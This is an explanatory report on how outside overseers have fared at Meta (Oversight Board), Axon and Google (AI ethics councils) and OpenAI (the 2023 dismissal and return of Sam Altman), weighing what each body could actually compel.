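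So Meta took some risk in obeying the ruling, since removing the video offended a government that could shut it out. Suspending the account would have silenced the country's most powerful politician during an election campaign, and Meta treated the suspension as its own decision to make. The board's five-year report mentions the order to remove the video but not Meta's refusal to suspend the account. The delay also limited what the ruling could achieve, because the threats had already been on Facebook for more than five months.

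### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, in which news organisations and other groups checked posts. Users would write corrections instead, through a system called Community Notes. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech. It dropped bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning for what it called less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but Reuters noted that Meta gave no data on error rates.

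Platformer reports that the announcement "blindsided" the board. In its first response, the board still welcomed Meta's decision to revise its approach to fact-checking. Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) reports that Ben Wyskida, a spokesperson for a rival group of critics called the Real Facebook Oversight Board, said the members had been "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" and should resign together, but they stayed.

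The rebuke came in April, with the board's first rulings on posts since the change. The board said Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not shown whether it had considered the effects on human rights beforehand. In some cases the board upheld Meta's decision to leave controversial posts up, including two about transgender people, on which its members were divided. In others it ordered Meta to remove racist slurs. It also made 17 recommendations. Among other things, it asked Meta to:

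- assess the harm the changes might do, especially in countries at war or in crisis
- improve its enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment
- clarify which hateful ideologies it bans
- measure how well Community Notes works and publish the results every six months

Reuters reported no recommendation that Meta bring the fact-checkers back. In April, three months after Meta decided to drop them, the board concentrated on the decision's side effects.

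Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up and did not comment on the others. It promised to answer the recommendations within 60 days. One recommendation was to compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of professional fact-checking, particularly where false information could endanger the public. In its progress list for the second half of 2025, Meta marked this as "Assessing Feasibility", the same label as in its previous update. A year after ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, Meta had not committed to finding out whether Community Notes worked as well.

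### The board in 2026

Meta did ask the board for an opinion on taking Community Notes abroad, and the board accepted the request in November 2025. According to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta asked which factors it should consider in an international launch and how to weigh them. That question does not cover whether Meta should expand the system at all or whether it should keep paying fact-checkers elsewhere.

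In a 2026 opinion, the board accepted that Community Notes can add useful information, but warned that they could contribute to harm in countries with repressive governments, violent political divisions, large disinformation networks, risky elections or armed conflict. In September Meta announced that it would test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts.

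The Oversight Board (2026) replied that some of the 16 countries had the risks it had listed. It credited Meta with testing before a full launch, as the board had recommended. But Meta had not sent the first report the board had requested, on how the company would decide which countries were safe enough. The board also wanted the American results published before any expansion, and objected to Meta's treating notes as a substitute for fact-checking. Meta had told the board that the two served different purposes, and many notes rely on fact-checkers' work.

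Meta's published figures don't settle the matter. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that 1.4 million contributors had produced a little over 50,000 notes in a year and a half, or one for every 28 people who signed up. A note appears only if contributors with different political views agree on it, which keeps out partisan notes but also most others. Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many false posts went without one.

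Meta gave the board more power over accounts in the same period. Users could previously appeal to the board about posts, but not about losing an account, which is a much heavier penalty. In 2026 the board began reviewing account bans in a pilot. In June, it said that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The pilot's effect will depend on how many such cases the board can hear.

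The Board also continued to overrule Meta in individual cases. In September it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, that falsely showed a local politician in Britain using hate speech against refugees, as it explained in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board also ordered Facebook to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations.

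On 20 October, two weeks before the American midterm elections, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta over two publicised errors. Meta had removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump, and its fraud controls had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. The board replied that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the errors, and asked why No Kings was not on the list for cross-check, a system that had once given celebrities too much protection. The omission left the movement without that protection in the weeks before an election, when a mistake would do most harm.

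This was a statement, not a ruling, so Meta did not have to act on it. Still, it marks a change in the board's habits. Paolo Carozza, a law professor and one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer in December 2025 that imitating a court had "constrained" the board, because courts wait for cases. Platformer had criticized the board for its silence that year about reports that Meta's chatbots could hold "sensual" conversations with children and that the company earned billions of dollars from fraudulent ads. Meta disputes much of this reporting.

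### What "implemented or in progress" includes

The board and Meta both publish counts of how many of the board's recommendations Meta has carried out. Meta had answered 326 by the end of 2025. The board's most detailed breakdown covers 317, as of August 2025. The board counted 74 per cent as implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, already being done.

| Status according to the board, August 2025 | Number | Share of 317 |
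|---|---|---|
| Meta published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Meta published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta said it had implemented the advice or already did it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

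The first four rows add up to 243, or 77 per cent, slightly more than the 74 per cent the board announced, and the whole table is two short of 317. These discrepancies are small. More important, published evidence of even partial implementation exists for only 107 recommendations, about a third. Four months later, the five-year report restated the broad category as a claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The board's home page still gives 60 per cent as "Implemented or In Progress", close to the total of the first three rows.

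The board requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented, and it publishes the breakdown. Meta uses a looser standard, marking a recommendation "complete" when it has finished what it intends to do, even if it had agreed to only part of the advice. For the second half of 2025, Meta reported on 89 recommendations and marked 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two closed. The list omits recommendations Meta had closed earlier, so it does not give an overall completion rate.

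Researchers' access to data is a good example. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow what was spreading on Facebook, and offered the Meta Content Library instead. The board asked Meta to make sure the new tool was at least as good, and said it would consider this done when a survey showed that 75 per cent of users could reasonably carry on their research. Meta described various improvements to the library and marked the recommendation complete, but reported no such survey. In the same list, it marked as complete a recommendation to publish figures on account restrictions by region and country, citing reports that cover the European Union.

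The gap can last for years, as it has with the board's advice on elections. After its 2023 ruling on a Brazilian general's speech, the board asked Meta to create a framework for judging its own work during elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had done so. In its five-year report, the board welcomed this but said it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, the board still complained that Meta had no public measures of its election performance.

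### Why a high rate can go with little say

If Meta accepted all 17 of the board's April 2025 recommendations, the board would have a success rate of 100 per cent on the largest change to Meta's rules since the board began, but the change would still stand. The rate measures how Meta responds to the board's recommendations, so it leaves out decisions that Meta made without asking the board. It also counts a recommendation for clearer notices to users the same as one to suspend a prime minister.

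The board also chooses what to ask for, and it has learned from experience what Meta is likely to accept. It wrote in its five-year report that it had come to focus on using the influence it has to the greatest effect. That is sensible, but it would raise the acceptance rate even if Meta became no more willing to listen. At Meta, then, the overseers themselves may be holding back by dropping demands they expect the company to refuse.

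Advisory opinions are also limited because Meta frames the question and can withdraw it, as it did over Ukraine. Carozza told Platformer it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on individual posts meant much on their own. He thinks they are useful if the board connects them to wider problems. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the board's creation, Dawn reported in December 2025. He thought a useful overseer would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work.

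### The case for the board

Many of the recommendations Meta accepted affect very large numbers of people. Meta now tells users which rule they allegedly broke. Strikes count towards account restrictions, and since early 2025 users who commit a first, less serious violation can take a short lesson instead of receiving one. In three months nearly 3 million people started the lesson, and more than 80 per cent of them finished it. The board's ruling on Iran's 2022 protests led Meta to allow the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", as a political statement. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29 per cent on the accounts measured.

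Meta lists a dozen such assessments, most of which rest on its own internal data. They generally compare the periods before and after a change, so other events can distort them. The board calculated that widely viewed posts containing "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", became 19.5 per cent more common after Meta stopped removing them so readily. It compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, between the two periods, so people would probably have used the word more often anyway. Meta had also requested the board's opinion on the word, which suggests some of its managers already wanted to change the rule.

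The board has obtained information that nobody else could get. At its urging, Meta commissioned an outside review of how it had moderated posts about Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021, and the reviewers found that Meta's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, criticizes the board but credits it with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms.

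Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that it had given campaigners and governments one open place to raise complaints, where before they had needed to know someone at Facebook. She gave it a C and said she would still have set it up. Carozza thinks the board does the most good outside the United States. Platformer suggests this is because Meta's leaders care less about other countries. The Hun Sen case only partly fits this explanation, since Meta gave way on the video but not on the account.

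Supporters can also fairly point out that no other large platform has accepted a body that can overrule it on even one post. The board has offered its services to others, and its *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urges them to accept some outside scrutiny. Without the board, Meta could have made the same changes in January 2025, and nobody would have had the right to a public answer about them.

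The board's dependence on Meta's money remains its weak point. Meta added $30 million to the trust in 2024, and the board cut its budget in the same period. In April 2025 Meta confirmed it would fund the board through 2027, with at least $35 million a year. Klonick thinks this arrangement makes members less willing to push back, because for many of them the work is "a very nice paycheck". Douek writes in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* that the board has power over Meta only as much, and only for as long, as Meta allows. The members are now opposing Meta over fact-checking as the last year of promised funding approaches.

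## Advisory boards at Axon and Google: resignation and dissolution

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, promised only to consult its AI ethics board, which was much less than Meta promised the Oversight Board. In 2022 Axon broke that promise, nine of the board's 12 members resigned together, and the company paused the project they objected to. Google had dissolved a similar council in 2019 before it met.

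### What Axon's board achieved by giving advice

Axon is also the largest American maker of police body cameras. It set up the ethics board in 2018 and filled it with academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. According to Biometric Update, the company planned to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* covered face recognition. After a year of research, the board concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras, particularly across races and genders, and asked Axon not to develop it for them. According to the report, Axon agreed. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. Members later said that Axon had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and had promoted laws on licence-plate readers, but had rejected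 other advice.

The board got Axon to hold back face recognition, which the company could probably have sold because police forces wanted it. But Axon had no face recognition product on the market to withdraw, and it gained a reputation for caution.

### The vote on the armed drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could fire from a drone or a robot. *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on it. The lead author, the law professor Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

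A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and a Taser fired from a distance might save some of them. For that reason the board considered a trial of a drone carrying a Taser, but only a small one, in which police would use the drone where approaching someone would endanger an officer.

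The members designed the safest trial they could, then voted on whether it should go ahead. Under their design, the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the trial, and Axon would disable the drones of any force that misused them.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. The evidence that Tasers reduce violence was also mixed. One study in Chicago found that officers used force 10 per cent more often after receiving Tasers and fired their guns no less often, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough, given the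 lives at stake.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The board had about 48 hours' warning (Henriquez, *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*, 2022). It had not yet explained its vote to Axon, and it had never evaluated drones in schools. Friedman said he "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (The Markup, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

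Under the plan, drones would wait in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly one to the gunman using the school's cameras. If the Taser failed, the operator could ram the drone into him, Fortune (2022) reported. Board members pointed out that such gunmen often wear body armour, which defeats a Taser, and shut themselves in classrooms. Axon suggested cutting holes in the doors. The plan also depended on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

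The members first objected while still on the board. DroneDJ (2022) quotes a public statement in which the board called the company's actions "deeply regrettable". According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said he was pressing ahead and denied that he was exploiting the shootings. Input noted that by that Friday the press was reporting that members might leave en masse.

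Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on Monday 6 June 2022. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had always known they were "advisory only". But Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the police trial of the drone. Her resignation suggests that the way Axon treated the board mattered as much as the drone.

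Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022). Smith replied that he had meant the announcement to start a conversation. He conceded that the company had moved quickly and said that its delivery date was not a launch timeline (Government Fleet, *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022).

Smith went ahead despite the board's vote, the members' private pleas and their public rebuke, but stopped on the day most of them resigned. This is good evidence that the resignations mattered. But other critics were active at the same time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that employed one of the nine members who resigned, had urged people to challenge Smith in a public question session on Reddit (EFF). Nobody can say whether the resignations or the wider outcry would have been enough alone.

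### Did the pause last?

Axon had promised only a pause. In January 2023 Smith presented new drone technology and partnerships with several drone makers at a company conference, while Axon described the Taser drone for schools as "an idea, not a product" (The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*). In July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian manufacturer that had fitted some of its drones with a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a rifle shot. That September Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

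Shareholders did not stop the project either. A proposal to end it, which cited the resignations, won 13.67 per cent of the vote, according to the investor network PRI. Open MIC, which campaigned against the drone, says Axon restarted work within months of the pause.

There is no sign that Axon has sold a Taser drone since then, but it has moved much further into police drones. In November 2026 it agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Selling police both drones and Tasers leaves Axon well placed to combine them, though the deal is not evidence that it will.

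Another company has meanwhile brought a similar idea to schools. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported in July that schools in three states would have such drones in the new academic year. According to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), remote pilots can send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at Deltona High School in Florida, and the supplier aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. Axon's board had worried that an armed drone from Axon would encourage rivals with fewer safeguards, but a rival introduced one even though Axon had held back. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is not enough and "law needs to be a backstop".

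The resignations led the ethics board to disband soon afterwards, and in September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. The council considers "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, which also offers a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

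In December 2025 Axon reversed the old board's best-known achievement when it began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council. He did not report what the council advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether it objected.

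Smith can reasonably argue for a new test because the old board had said the technology was not *yet* reliable enough. But he also wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout, which seems inconsistent with its 2019 agreement not to develop face matching. Friedman, now an outside critic, told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and that the trial lacked transparency and accountability (Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*).

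Alberta's privacy commissioner said Edmonton police had started the trial without her approval, while the police said they did not need it for a trial (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). By April 2026 the system had had an outage and the police were considering an extension (CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition*, 2026). The board's advice had kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for six years, including more than three years after most board members had left.

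### Google's council, which never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company had published AI principles the year before, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. The council's eight outside members were to discuss hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions.

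Google's council would have had less influence than Axon's board. It could not veto projects, and Google had not promised to follow its advice. Four meetings a year would have left little time to examine any one product, whereas Axon's board spent a year on a single weapon.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The petition accused her of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. Others criticised the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days of the announcement, saying that the council was not the right forum for him. Google could have angered conservatives by dropping James or prolonged the fight with its staff by keeping her. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, it ended the council and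 said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Google's council never had anything to oversee, though it is sometimes listed as a failure of independent oversight. Google's managers chose the members without consulting the staff and abolished the council when the staff protested. Employees were the only people who constrained Google that week, and they did so by stopping an attempt at oversight. Axon and Google could both abolish their boards without asking anyone, which Meta cannot do as easily while the trust that funds its Oversight Board still has money.

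### What a resignation costs, and what it gives up

A resignation hurts a company most when the public is already paying attention. Axon's plan was in the national news, and the nine members of its ethics board who resigned did so together and gave their reasons. Company directors who leave before bad news often give none. At Google, Acquisti withdrew from the council alone, and his withdrawal did not end it.

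The members' reputations mattered too, because Axon could tell customers that civil-liberties lawyers and law professors had examined its products. Friedman told The Record that outsiders had often attacked the members for working with the company, and that after the resignations several people in civil-liberties and racial-justice groups wrote to say they had been right both to do the work and to stop. If they had stayed, Axon would have learned that it could skip consulting the board and still have its endorsement.

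It also helped that Axon had no customers for the Taser drone and no income from it, and had promised a working prototype only for the following year. Axon decided within days, as in a crisis, but it gave up very little by holding back. It expected more than $1.5 billion in revenue in 2023, so losing its ethics board evidently did not ruin its business. Resignations over the body cameras it already sold would have been a far harder test, and nothing in this record suggests that Axon would have given way.

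In return for a pause, the members gave up what they called "an unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning. They had known about Project ION for about a year before the announcement. The non-disclosure agreements they had signed still bound them after they left. They could publish their report on the drone only because Axon had already announced the project, and they could not warn anyone about unannounced products they had seen.

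A board can also use this sanction only once, because the company then chooses the replacements. Jordan-McBride, who could no longer find out for herself, told The Record that she hoped the new council's members were "asking the hard questions".

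## OpenAI, November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

Unlike Axon's ethics board, which could only give advice and resign, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. By Monday almost all the company's employees had threatened to resign unless the directors brought him back and stepped down. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

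Boards usually dismiss chief executives after bad results, as at General Motors and Boeing. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while the company was thriving, a year after it launched ChatGPT, and most people with money in it wanted him to stay. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when overseers act against the financial interests around them. It is less direct evidence of whether a board can stop a dangerous project, because the directors objected to how Altman treated them and did not order the company to stop anything.

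### Who controlled OpenAI, and who could leave it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a form of AI more capable than people, would benefit all of humanity. As computing costs rose, it created a business in 2019 that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board controlled this business, and investors had no say in choosing the directors. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

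In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity, so they had nothing to gain from higher profits.

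Employees owned shares, and Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let staff sell some of theirs. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in 2023 and supplied computing power (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft also licensed OpenAI's technology and held 49 per cent of its for-profit branch, according to *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023).

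The directors could therefore decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop the staff from leaving. Novo Nordisk's foundation also controls a business, but the staff did not threaten to leave when it replaced the company's directors. A company whose main assets are a few hundred researchers and a supply of computing power can lose most of its value in a week if both go elsewhere.

### What the directors held against Altman

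In its announcement, the board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Those came out over the next two and a half years, mostly from Toner and McCauley.

The best known of these is about ChatGPT. Toner testified that the directors learned of its November 2022 launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later sued OpenAI, and is the mother of four of his children. On this point, though, her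 account agrees with Toner's.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists three more:

- Late in 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to the GPT-4 model. Toner later found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft ran a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved, and Altman did not inform the directors.
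- The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Two of these examples concern safety, but in each the directors complained that Altman had misinformed them or not informed them at all. Jensen observed that outside directors on company boards depend on the chief executive for most of what they know. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. If those doubts were justified, the directors could not have overseen safety, whether or not any particular product was dangerous.

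In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's safety practices and compared them unfavourably with those of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman tried to have her removed from the board, according to a Bloomberg report cited by OODA Loop.

### How four directors became a majority

Sutskever described the preparations under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it "didn't seem feasible" while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. During 2023, the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Zilis left the board for unrelated reasons.

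These departures cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered the number of votes needed to remove the chief executive from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors made exactly four, so the plan required all of them.

The independent directors discussed Altman with Sutskever and asked him for evidence. Sutskever thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman. He sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing format because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

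Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as did many of the claims, which Sutskever did not check. He wrote that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also wrote, on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Asked why he had not checked with Brockman, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

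One section of the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the joint safety committee. By 2025 Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He said he had thought he knew, but only second-hand. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several named employees. Sutskever did not know whether they had, and could not recall discussing it with them.

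Sutskever said in the deposition that the process had been rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He is not a neutral witness, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and had publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. But he was describing his own mistakes, and his account of who checked what is more detailed than anyone else's.

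The directors had some reason to hurry. If one of the four had changed sides, or if Altman had found out and pressed for new directors, they would have lost their majority. Sutskever himself had supported removing Toner at one point that autumn. The directors could still have asked a few of the people named in the memo what they had seen. That would have increased the risk of a leak, but it would have shown them which accusations they could defend in public.

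### Friday to Sunday

On 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had fired him. Altman asked whether he could do anything to help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The public announcement followed within minutes, and Microsoft had hardly any warning.

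The board made Murati interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman and director but said he would stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. An internal memo soon told staff that Altman's dismissal was not about "malfeasance", which ruled out the most obvious explanation and left employees to guess at the real one. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

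Altman gathered advisers at his home in San Francisco, and investors began pressing for his return. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". At one point Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By Saturday night, news reports said the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but had then missed the deadline.

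Meanwhile, Sutskever testified, the directors discussed a merger on the Saturday or Sunday in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. The directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, though this is one person's memory of a call two years earlier.

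Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. This was a defensible reading of the board's duty, though many people took it as proof that she was reckless. The directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission, and the survival of the business mattered only as a means to it. If they were never willing to risk the company's collapse, they could not resist anyone able to cause it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 she was definitely wrong.

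On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati was planning to rehire them both, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, whereas Nestlé's board had a permanent successor ready on the day it dismissed Freixe.

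### Monday to Wednesday

Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, according to the article on Hao's book. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Counts of the signatures vary because people kept signing after the letter appeared. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 of about 770 employees, or at least 91 per cent. The highest count is 745, or 97 per cent. Both fit the common description of "more than 90 per cent".

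Some of the 745 people who signed the letter might not have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had done so. Anyone who refused risked staying at a company that most of its staff had left, if the threat was carried out, or working under Altman again, if it succeeded. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. But Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier than usual, so the directors had good reason to take the threat seriously. The dispute ended before anyone could find out how many would go.

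Shear threatened to resign unless the directors who had hired him gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, another article in The Batch. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return with a new board (PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023)). Shear said he was "deeply pleased".

The directors kept their legal power after Sutskever changed his mind. The removal of Altman and Brockman had left only four directors, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still made up a majority without him. No court or shareholder vote overruled them. They agreed to the reversal because they had nobody to run the company, and it might have collapsed within days.

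The settlement took effect on 29 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Its other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. In messages published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers, and Taylor welcomed a non-voting observer from Microsoft to the board. Thrive's share purchase went ahead. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside review of what had happened.

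### The WilmerHale review

A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. On 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and returned Altman to the board.

The findings are more favourable to the old board than the announcement might suggest. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that the statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. It found that they dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust between them and him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

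WilmerHale criticised the board for dismissing Altman hastily, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him answer its concerns. The board believed that dismissing him would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's deposition later supported most of this.

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But a board rarely has to dismiss a chief executive, and it may reasonably do so even when it doesn't have to. The published summary does not cover whether Altman had misled the directors, or whether WilmerHale thought a reasonable board could have dismissed him for what he had done.

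Nobody has published a full report of WilmerHale's review, and *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the lack of a written one surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved in the review disputed his account. Enron's directors, whose reputations were far worse, had produced a detailed public report that criticised them by name. Without a similar report, outsiders cannot tell which complaints about Altman WilmerHale confirmed, rejected or never examined.

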